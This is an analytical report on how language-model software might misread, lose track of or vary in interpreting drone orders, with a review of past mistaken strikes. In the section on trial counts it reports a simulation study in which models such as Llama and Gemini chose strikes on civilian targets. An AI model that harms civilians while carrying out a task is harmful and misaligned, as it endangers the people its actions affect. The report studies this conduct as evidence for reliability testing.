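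Doctrine is also a poor sample of how soldiers talk, because manuals use complete sentences and defined terms that a platoon's radio traffic lacks. The translation models performed badly when the subject changed, so an army should not assume that training on field manuals will carry over to radio messages. Recordings of real exercises, labeled with what each speaker meant, would be more useful but much more expensive.

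Fine-tuned knowledge also goes out of date. The 2025 brevity manual, which replaced the 2023 edition, added 22 terms, removed one and changed or clarified 26 others. "Watching" was among the additions, so a model trained on the earlier edition would not have learned its air-defence meaning.

Retrieval avoids this by searching current documents when an order arrives and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. An army can update the documents without retraining the model. But the software must first decide which words to look up, and it may miss "visual" or "continue" because they look like ordinary English. A search for "contact" would return all three meanings in the brevity manual, and the model would still have to choose among them.

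Past messages might help more than definitions. Moslem found that GPT-3.5 translated better when the prompt included earlier translations of similar sentences than when it included randomly chosen ones. A drone system could likewise retrieve earlier orders along with what the speakers turned out to mean. The examples would have to come from the same kind of unit as the speaker, because the way a helicopter crew uses "contact" is poor evidence of what an infantry patrol means by it.

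A readback in plain words would show which meaning the software chose, but spelling out every code would use up much of the time that the codes save. The software could instead expand only the words whose possible meanings lead to different actions. In the example order, that would add a few words about "contact" and none about "watch".

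## Can a model keep track of orders that have been changed or cancelled?

Software that interprets an order correctly can still end up following the wrong instructions, because commanders change their orders. They often do this with a fragmentary order, a short message that changes part of an earlier order and leaves the rest in force. A US Army task standard on the University of Toledo's website allows such orders to be oral or written, and limits them to the parts that have changed. According to an older Department of Defense dictionary entry, *fragmentary order*, this removes the need to restate the basic order. The recipient therefore has to assemble the current order from several messages.

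### Three changes to one order

Suppose the drone receives the example order at 1300, and three short messages follow. The target is the white truck throughout.

| Message | Start | Place | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300: the original order | 1400 | North bridge | No crossing unless Bravo Two reports contact |
| 1310: "Make that the south bridge." | 1400 | South bridge | No crossing unless Bravo Two reports contact |
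| 1320: "Start at 1500 instead." | 1500 | South bridge | No crossing unless Bravo Two reports contact |
| 1330: "Cancel the river restriction." | 1500 | South bridge | Crossing allowed, not required |

Each message leaves room for plausible mistakes.

| After | Wrong version | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1310 | Watch both bridges | The software adds the new bridge without removing the old one |
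| 1310 | Watch the south bridge, with no limit on crossing | It treats the message as a complete new order |
| 1320 | Watch the north bridge from 1500 | It applies the new time to the original order |
| 1330 | Never cross the river | It deletes the exception and keeps the ban |
| 1330 | Return to base | It cancels the whole order |

Reading back only the latest change would miss several of these errors. If the drone replies "start 1500", the operator will approve, even if the software has gone back to the north bridge.

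The 1310 message also has an ambiguity that record-keeping cannot fix. The original order used the north bridge to identify the truck. The new message could mean that the same truck has moved, or that the commander now wants a different white truck at the south bridge.

### Old values stay in view

When a commander changes an order that named the north bridge, the words "north bridge" remain in the text the language model works from. A model on its own has nothing like the box on a form, where a new entry replaces the old one. *Learning to Forget* (2026) explains that in the standard design, every stored piece of text takes part in every step of the calculation, and nothing selectively suppresses the outdated pieces.

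*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) measured the effect with 39 models. Each model read a list in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", repeatedly received new values, and then had to give the latest value for each category. When every category had three values (an original and two changes), accuracy averaged 94%. With 300 values per category, it averaged 3%. Over half of the wrong answers were older values from the same category, and only 0.2% were values that had never appeared.

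The 94% is the more relevant figure, since no commander will change the bridge 299 times, and it includes some very small models. Models differed widely. On a scale that runs to about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 22. Experiments have produced different results on which old value tends to come back. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), errors after a few updates were mostly the values just before the latest, while Chattaraj and Raj found that errors were mostly the earliest values.

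Shortening the text removes some old values but can also remove current ones. *Governance Decay* showed that agents often break a rule once a summary has left it out. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test of an agent that kept its own limited notes. The agent's accuracy on facts that had changed fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24 times longer.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

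Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiment on this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems, into small pieces. In one word problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, it was first told only that he was getting ready for a snowball fight, then received his speed, his target and the melting rate in separate messages. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

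Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when an instruction was split across messages than when the model received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Even splitting an instruction into two messages caused trouble for the two models they checked.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to early guesses: models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the facts, then built on it even when later messages contradicted it. The models also relied too much on the first and last messages, which in the example are the original order and the cancellation of the restriction. A drone with the same bias might watch the north bridge from 1400 with permission to cross the river, a combination that nobody ordered.

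The experiment is an imperfect match for fragmentary orders. Its later messages filled in missing details and never replaced earlier ones, whereas a military order should be usable from the start. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the explanation, attributing the problem to a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. If this is right, an army could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on conventions, for example that "make that" always replaces one detail and leaves the others unchanged.

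Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test with the same kinds of task. Splitting the instruction lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 by 16 points and the older GPT-4o by 19 points.

They also replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged." Scores rose by about three points on average. They rose by 22 points for function calls, the task most like issuing commands to a drone, but fell by 13 for writing code. This complicates readbacks, because a drone that reads back its plan after every message adds outdated plans to the text it works from. The operator still needs the readbacks, but the software doesn't have to feed old ones to the model.

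### Cancelled rules that models still follow

Continuing to follow a cancelled rule is a different error from forgetting a rule. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) gave models coding tasks with extra requirements, each to include an empty function with a specific name, then withdrew one requirement. The small model Qwen3 8B still included the unwanted function in 1% of cases when there had been two extra requirements, 24% when there had been five and 40% when there had been eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 attempts each.

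The best models may therefore cope well with a short list of cancellations. A small model aboard a drone that has lost its link is more worrying, especially if the commander has set many restrictions that day.

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested small models on formatting rules that a user added, changed and withdrew over four to eight turns. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the types of rules that the training covered.

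| Version | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 80% | 11% |
| Plus a list of current rules | 89% | 8% |
| Plus a list that also names withdrawn rules, marked "do not follow" | 89% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned to write its own list of rules | 94% | 26% |
| Same, with extra training against following withdrawn rules | 90% | 4% |

The fine-tuned model in the fourth row wrote a fully correct list, including the withdrawn rules, 92% of the time, but it then followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the original model. The extra training mostly fixed this, although the rate was 9% for a mix that included unfamiliar kinds of rule.

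It is unclear whether software should mention a cancelled rule to the model. Naming withdrawn rules tripled the error rate here, but in Zhu's test a one-sentence note about the cancellation reduced the error rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, and a note stating what to do instead reduced it to 4.7%. "You may cross the river" is therefore probably a safer message than "Cancel the river restriction."

### Changing a task already under way

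Commanders often change an order after a drone has started to carry it out. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models handle changes to a user's instructions in 181 web tasks. For example, a user might ask for a daytime flight, then accept an overnight one if it is more than $150 cheaper. The models met every requirement in 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 37%. The steps they took right after a change were appropriate a little over two-thirds of the time.

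The changes may not be the main reason for these low scores. On 30 of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared giving the requirements gradually with giving them all at the start. Gradual delivery improved 32% of results and worsened 28%. But those tasks only added requirements, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a new instruction overrides an old one.

Models that turn words directly into robot movement do far worse. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of such models in simulation in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*. The models completed 95.8% of the original object-handling tasks, but only 1.6% when a new instruction named a different object partway through. Success rates were higher, between 36% and 69%, when the new instruction changed where to put the object, partly because the robot could keep hold of what it was carrying.

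When a robot did complete a task with a new object, it had usually finished the old task first. DM0.5, the model that handled these changes most successfully, did so in 184 of 192 cases. A surveillance drone that behaved this way would waste time on the wrong truck, and an armed drone might attack that truck.

Even an order to stop may not work. *DeRail* (2026) trained a robot model further on the instruction "remain still", then gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. The robot often kept moving, particularly when its gripper was already close to an object.

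In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot that had already started the wrong task completed the corrected one 7% of the time. When it retraced its movements before starting the corrected task, success rose to 91% for one model and 100% for another. A drone can fly back to where it was, but it can't undo a missile launch. Drones that fly to coordinates should again avoid most of these failures, because a new destination replaces the old one in the autopilot.

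### Late messages and two commanders

Suppose the commander sends "south bridge" at 1310 and "back to the north bridge" at 1315. The drone is behind a hill, and a relay delivers the messages in reverse order. Software that follows whichever message arrived last will send the drone to the south bridge. No published test appears to measure how models handle orders that arrive out of sequence.

The closest evidence comes from systems that search stored facts. A search for the current bridge matches every message that mentions a bridge, old or new. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of managing stored facts, one of which kept every version. Both methods ranked the same statement first for every question. Yet when the facts carried no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 30 points with one model and 66 with another, so the other statements in the search results strongly affected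 the answers. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated fact with an outdated one made two small models less accurate, and every answer that became wrong gave the outdated value.

A message can also arrive in time but take effect too late. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) notes that a robot may complete more actions while its software is still working out a correction, so the software has to account for them. If the drone crosses the river while the software is processing a new ban, "do not cross" no longer settles whether it should turn back, which means crossing again, or stay on the far side. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a system may need to cancel an action already under way, compensate for it or hand it to a person. The survey found limited direct evidence on the full sequence from a spoken correction to cancelling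 the outdated action.

When two people give the same drone conflicting orders, timestamps can't settle whose order it should follow. If a platoon leader wants it at the south bridge and a company commander wants it at the north one, a drone that follows the latest speaker could fly back and forth until its battery runs out. Existing tests of conflicting instructions mostly assume a fixed ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, places the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools, but this wouldn't settle a conflict between two officers because both would count as users.

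An army therefore has to decide who controls the drone and give the software that information separately. Someone may also have the authority to change one part of an order but not another. The platoon leader might be free to choose the bridge but not to lift a river restriction that battalion headquarters set to protect another unit. In that case, the 1330 message should have no effect, even if the software interprets it correctly.

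### Four ways to keep orders current

| Remedy | Cost | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the full order | Airtime, and another chance to misspeak or mishear | Older versions still in the model's text |
| A log of orders in force | Extra processing and a program to maintain it | An amendment that the software misread when updating the log |
| Version numbers | All senders must share one sequence | A correctly numbered change that the software applies to the wrong detail |
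| Expiry times | Renewals, which need a working link | A change before the time runs out |

Restating the order recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In the test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 93% on four tasks when it received complete instructions and 59% when the instructions were split across several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the split score to 65%. Restating them all once at the end raised it to 77%, but in a real operation nobody knows which message will be the last.

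The software can restate the order, which saves airtime. In the web tests, combining all the instructions so far into one current version raised DeepSeek's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and cut steps by about a tenth. Resetting the browser at each change lowered the score to 0.59, because the model lost useful progress. Similarly, a drone halfway to the south bridge should continue from there when the start time changes.

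A log does this more systematically. After the three messages, it might contain:

```
target:   white truck         original order, 1300
place:    south bridge        change 1, 1310
start:    15:00               change 2, 1320
river:    crossing allowed    change 3, 1330
```

In Zhu's test, a program compiled the current requirements from such a log before each request. None of the 2,968 outputs followed a withdrawn requirement. The method used about 1.5 times as many tokens, and 7% to 11% of the outputs were in a format the software couldn't read. In a drone, an unreadable output could leave the previous order running.

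These logs were also correct by design. If the software misreads the 1330 message as cancelling the mission, the log will preserve the mistake. The operator should therefore see the whole log after each change, with the new line marked.

Version numbers make it possible to put late messages in the right order and detect missing ones. A drone that has changes 1 and 3 can request change 2. But version numbers work better when an ordinary program handles them than when they appear in the text the model reads. In *Ground Truth First*, a system that gave the model explicit versions of each fact answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, compared with 79 for one that kept the history as plain text. The versioned records had reintroduced outdated values. The program should keep the old versions for checking and pass only the current ones to the model.

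Expiry times are useful when a cancellation might never arrive. They appear to be untested for orders, but *ERRAND* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off, which is that an agent isn't doing its task while it stops to check whether its information is still true. If permission to cross the river expires while the link is down, the drone stays on its own side, but if a ban on crossing expires, the drone may cross while nobody can stop it. Permissions should therefore expire by default, while bans should last until someone with the authority lifts them.

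## Why can the same order produce different actions?

A drone may watch one truck in Monday's exercise and another on Tuesday after what appears to be the same order, even if the log of orders is correct. One cause is run-to-run variation, in which the same model produces different outputs from the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because software often picks words partly at random. Some remains when that randomness is off, because a computer's rounding errors can depend on how busy the server is. In other cases, the input differed because the commander changed a word or the model also read a message that wasn't there on Monday.

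Most of the measurements come from maths problems, geography and general questions. The rates won't apply to drone orders, but the causes will, because all language models work in much the same way.

### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula that an earlier section used for candidate trucks, plus one extra number, the temperature T:

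```
probability of option i = exp(score i / T) / (exp(score 1 / T) + ... + exp(score n / T))
```

Suppose the model has to fill in the target of an order, and truck A scores 2 while truck B scores 1. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a target at random, so the same order can produce truck A on one run and truck B on another.

| Temperature | Truck A | Truck B |
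|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software takes the option with the highest score. Temperature never changes which truck scores highest, so if the commander meant truck B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the drone's error rate from 73% to 100%.

Randomness is useful for writing stories but has little value in interpreting an order. It could also lead drones in a swarm to choose different targets. If ten drones each interpreted this order separately at temperature 1, the chance that all ten would choose the same truck would be about 4%. Interpreting the order once and sending the result to all ten avoids this disagreement.

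Developers can also keep the randomness but make it repeatable with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *Deterministic Inference*, a documentation page for SGLang, a free program for running models, describes a mode in which the same prompt and seed always give the same response, so a prompt and seed that once produced truck B will produce it every time.

Some models no longer offer these controls. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the Anthropic model ignores the temperature setting, so a developer who still sets it to 0 may wrongly believe the randomness is off.

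### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, for example:

```
(1,000 + 4) + 4:   1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding 4 again still gives 1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4):   1,008 rounds to 1,010
```

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows the same effect on a real computer. Adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

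Every score in a language model comes from very long sums. A graphics processor may split such a sum among many small processors and then combine the parts. The fastest way to split it depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing at the same time. Other people's requests can therefore change the order of the additions in yours, and with it the last digits of the scores, even though no information passes between the requests.

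The same order can produce different actions because the model processes it in a batch with other users' requests, which the person giving the order can't predict. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the small processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations in question give identical results whenever the whole batch is identical.

Such a small difference changes the output only if the two best options are almost tied. But a changed word becomes part of the text the model works from, so everything after it can change too. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

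Both are true, so variation in the text isn't necessarily an error. But if a real error appeared in 8 of 1,000 runs, a developer who repeated the order ten times would miss it 92% of the time.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often final answers change when only the load on the server changes. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, under three levels of load.

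| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at the three levels | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Accuracy hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed that any answers had changed.

A drone's structured task is much shorter than a worked maths solution, so there are fewer places for the text to diverge. That advantage shrinks if the model reasons at length before it writes the task. Server load is also likely to differ between testing and use. A server that interprets orders for a battalion's drones may handle one request at a time on the test range and dozens at once in a battle, so developers should test it under both loads.

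### Repeatable modes and their cost

Keeping the order of additions the same for every batch prevents rounding differences. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slowed the software. A set of requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with its first version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's repeatable mode with its two faster setups. In the worst test, 50 trials in the normal mode produced 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode produced one.

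SGLang and its main free rival, vLLM, now offer such a mode, but developers have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta. The modes can also be much slower than the early figures suggest. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that, on two larger models, the modes took 1.7 to 10 times as long per token as normal operation, although the extreme results came from overloaded servers. Their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

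A request that needs repeatable output can also slow down the others in its batch. In one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch to use the slower calculations, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and checking.

Even then, results may not repeat exactly. A server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request, and either can change the rounding. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs' repeatable modes under such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's scores matched exactly in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs produced mismatches in every type of test, and in one setup only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed. The model may still choose the same word when the scores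 differ. Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list of tested models and Gemma 3 isn't, so an army that needs repeatable output should start from that list and then run its own checks.

Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider for repeatable outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs with a seed, and a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, says the company is phasing out the setting. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses from the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts can vary even when the seed and the reported system version are the same.

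Repeatable output is most valuable when investigating an error. If a drone followed the wrong truck, investigators would want to replay the order. If the software picked the right truck in the replay, they could blame the operator for an error the software had made under heavier load. To replay the order properly, they would need the exact prompt, the camera image, the seed, and the same model, software and hardware.

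### Orders that only look the same

A repeatable mode guarantees the same output only for the same input, and commanders almost never repeat a live order exactly. "Watch the white truck near the north bridge" and "Keep eyes on the white truck by the north bridge" mean the same to a platoon, but a model receives different text and calculates different scores. The prompt may also include the current time, the morning's radio messages and a new camera frame, which the commander doesn't think of as part of the order.

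Details like these can change a model's answer, as reordering the rules often did for the open models in the logic puzzles. If a drone's software lists the candidate trucks in the order the camera detected them, the drone could pick a different truck after approaching from the other side.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reduce this variation. Fixed formats help because they leave fewer ways to phrase an order. Software can also leave irrelevant details, such as a message number, out of the text the model reads. To measure the remaining variation, a tester can write each order in several ways, shuffle the candidates, add harmless earlier messages and compare the resulting structured tasks. The model fails the test if the target changes, but differences in the wording of the readback are usually acceptable.

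### The same wrong answer every time

A model that gives more repeatable answers can be less accurate. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 214 m too far north, 39 m too far east | 316 m too far north, 2 to 3 m too far east |
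| Spread, north to south (standard deviation) | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Spread, east to west (standard deviation) | 32 m | 15 m |
| Typical error of one answer (root mean square) | 268 m | 317 m |

Gemini's answers clustered tightly around the wrong place. A typical answer from GPT-4o was closer to the monument, but someone who tested only for consistency would have preferred Gemini. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks to the north shifted both models' estimates towards them.

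The figures in the table fit a standard formula:

```
(typical error)^2 = (offset of the average)^2 + (spread)^2
```

Averaging a model's answers removes most of the spread between them but none of the offset they share. Averaging GPT-4o's 100 answers would reduce its error from 268 to about 218 metres. Gemini's error would stay at 316 metres, enough to put a drone over the wrong street each time. Both models are old, and a map lookup would avoid the problem for a monument whose position is on record.

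A lookup can also return the same wrong result every time. Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, had models locate 43 pieces of land from brief descriptions written around 1700, such as one starting on the south side of "the Black Water". Several models gave largely identical answers once they could use Google's lookup service, which returns the same result for the same query. But GPT-4.1's mean error was 37 km with the lookup and 28.5 km without it. The service is built for modern place names, and the models sometimes averaged a wrong first result with later ones, which kept the mistake in the final answer.

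### Combining several answers

Mioduski also tried to use the variation between runs. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, located each piece of land five times with different seeds. If at least three answers formed a cluster, with neighbouring points no more than half a kilometre apart, the method returned the centre of the cluster. Otherwise it returned the centre of all five.

| | One answer | Five combined |
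|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.4 km | 19.2 km |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 17.4 to 29.3 km | 13.6 to 25.0 km |
| Median error | 14.3 km | 12.2 km |
| Within 10 km | 13 of 43 | 15 of 43 |

Mioduski considers the improvement statistically significant, but the intervals overlap a lot and only two more pieces of land were located to within 10 km. Another single-answer run in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, had a mean error of 24.9 km, so some of the gain could be luck. The result was fairly robust to masking the landowners' names, which raised the combined method's mean error only to 20.6 km.

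Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, did not improve accuracy either. GPT-4o's mean error stayed between 32 and 33 km at every temperature from 0 to 1.2, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse at 0 than at 0.8.

An error of 19 km may be acceptable to a historian who wants to know which river basin a farm was in, but it is too large for finding a bridge. Averaging is also a bad way to combine readings of an order. If two runs give the north bridge, two the south bridge and one a ford between them, the average could be a point in the river with no crossing.

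Taking a majority vote across several runs is safer, but it strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. Suppose there are two trucks and the runs are independent. If each run picks the right truck 80% of the time, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. If each run is right 40% of the time, because the wrong truck is larger and nearer the camera, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

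### How many clean trials are enough?

One successful demonstration is weak evidence, because an unreliable system can easily succeed once. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a streak only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
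p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large
```

| Clean trials in a row | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that claims its software misreads fewer than one order in 100 needs about 300 trials without an error to support the claim. If one trial fails, the company needs about 470 in total. It can't fix the bug, drop the failed trial and keep counting, because the earlier successes belong to a different version of the software.

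The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A fully repeatable system that passes a test once will pass the identical test 300 times, but those runs count as only one trial. If the system varies, 300 repeats of one order show how reliably it handles that order, but almost nothing about how it handles others. A useful test needs 300 different orders, drawn from the speakers, places, weather and server loads the system will face. Repeating each order a few times helps find unstable interpretations, but 100 orders repeated three times don't count as 300 trials.

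Older research on military decisions suggests how much a single run can mislead. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets over several turns. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. If each model ran 30 simulations, Gemini made 27 of these strikes in total, so at least three of its simulations had none. Anyone who saw only one of those three could have concluded that Gemini avoids civilian targets. The simulations covered three regions, so they weren't exact repeats, and they tested the choice of targets, not the interpretation of orders.

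### When disagreement is worth having

Variation can also help reveal ambiguity, because a model that assigns similar probabilities to two readings of an order will tend to choose different ones on different runs. Software could interpret an order five times at temperature 1 and, if the results differ, ask the operator to clarify, much as Park and colleagues' system did with "pick a block".

Comparing repeated runs reveals an ambiguous order only if the model's probabilities reflect the ambiguity. If the model gives three white trucks probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%, five runs will all pick the same truck only about 1% of the time, so the software will almost always detect the ambiguity. If an overconfident model gives them 97%, 2% and 1%, all five runs will agree 86% of the time, and the drone will go ahead without asking. At temperature 0, the runs would nearly always agree in both cases,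 so a developer who removes the randomness to make the drone predictable also removes this warning.

The software should compare the structured tasks and ignore the wording. In the maths test, the text changed far more often than the final answer, so a drone that asked a question whenever its phrasing varied would ask too many questions. It also matters which part of the task varies, because disagreement doesn't always mean that the order was ambiguous. GPT-4o gave scattered coordinates for St. Anne's Column, although the request was clear, because it lacked the monument's exact location. Asking the speaker which monument he meant would not have helped.

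| What differs between runs | Likely reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The truck | The description fits several, or the picture is poor | Show the candidates and ask |
| The coordinates of one named place | The model is recalling a location | Look the place up |
| The end time, when the order gave none | The model is inventing a value | Leave the field blank and ask |
| Only the wording of the readback | Harmless variation | Carry on |
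| Nothing | The order is clear, or every run shares the same bias | Show a readback anyway |

Once the operator has answered, the software should save the structured task and work from it. If it reinterprets the original sentence at every route update, it could switch to a different truck each time.

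## What do mistaken strikes directed by people show about location errors?

Saving the structured task keeps a drone on one target, but that target may be the wrong building. No published case shows a language model sending a weapon to the wrong place by misreading an order, but people have sent weapons to the wrong place many times, and investigations of some of those strikes trace the error step by step. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

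The table compares five American strikes. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the last one, so that row depends partly on press reports.

| Strike | What people passed on | Matched against | Check that failed | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | The correct address of an arms agency | Maps that did not label the building | Databases with the embassy at its old address | 3 |
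| Near Kandahar, 2001 | The controller's own coordinates, by mistake | Nothing, since the bomb flew to the coordinates | No comparison with friendly positions | 3 US soldiers and at least 5 Afghan allies |
| Hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | Correct coordinates and a description of a headquarters | Buildings seen from a gunship at night | A no-strike list that nobody compared with the target | At least 42 |
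| Car, Kabul, 2021 | A white Toyota Corolla and a suspect compound | Live drone video | Hours of watching that never corrected the first guess | 10 |
| School, Minab, 2026 | Coordinates from a military target database | An old label for the building | Repeated reviews that reportedly left the label unchanged | 156 to about 180, depending on the source |

### Belgrade and the battery change

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to a House committee that July. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had the right street address but no map that showed which building stood there.

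An officer therefore estimated the position from house numbers on a parallel street, which works only if the numbers on both streets advance at about the same rate. This is a reasonable way to find a neighbourhood, but Tenet told the committee that it was entirely unsuitable for aiming a bomb. The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

Other officials then reviewed the target, partly by checking databases of places that forces must not hit. China had moved its embassy several years earlier, but the databases still listed the old site. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had updated the databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the building belonged to the arms agency and phoned colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the strike. China has not accepted that the bombing was an accident. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*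 cites Belgrade as an example of the known danger of relying on old target data.

In the best-known account of the strike near Kandahar on 5 December 2001, the error came from a satellite-navigation receiver rather than a map. The Washington Post published that account in March 2002, citing a senior defence official. An American air controller had used the receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, and then its battery died. After the controller changed the battery, the receiver displayed its own position, as it was designed to do, and the controller passed those coordinates to a B-52. The bomb landed on the Americans and the Afghan fighters with them. Some later accounts put the number of Afghan dead much higher than five.

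The coordinates were precise and in a valid format, so no check of the digits alone could have caught the error. Comparing the target with the position of the person requesting the strike would have caught it. A few lines of ordinary code could make that comparison and refuse any target close to friendly troops until somebody confirms it. A spoken interface could make the error harder to notice. If the controller only had to say "strike the marked position", nobody would read the digits aloud, and a colleague who knew the unit's own grid reference would have no chance to recognise it.

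### Kunduz, where a description beat the coordinates

The strike on the Kunduz hospital resembles a language model's grounding error more closely than the other four strikes do, because the crew had to match spoken words to a building in a picture. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the findings of the US military's investigation in November 2015, and the military published the investigation in April 2016.

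On the night of 3 October 2015, Afghan special forces asked for air support for their plan to clear the Taliban from the local headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence agency. They supplied the correct coordinates, which American troops relayed to an AC-130 gunship. The hospital, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, stood about 400 metres from the headquarters. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates days before.

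The gunship had taken off early for what its crew thought was an emergency, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals. Its equipment for sending video and electronic messages then failed. The crew also believed somebody had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where the targeting system was less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the sensor pointed at an open field.

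The crew knew that a field couldn't be the target, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description from forces on the ground. Those forces had described a large walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly matched, and the crew could see no sign at night that it was a hospital. When they asked for more details, the forces on the ground described the headquarters in terms that also fitted the hospital.

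| Moment | Where the supplied coordinates pointed | Where the crew looked |
|---|---|---|
| In the distant orbit | An open field | The hospital |
| Back in the original orbit | The intelligence headquarters | The hospital |
| A minute before firing | The intelligence headquarters | The hospital, whose coordinates they sent to their own headquarters |

The middle row shows the crew's best chance to recover. The coordinates now led to the right building, but by then the crew trusted the description more, with good reason, because the coordinates had just led to a field. Still, the disagreement between the coordinates and the description was a warning, and neither the crew nor the troops on the ground resolved it.

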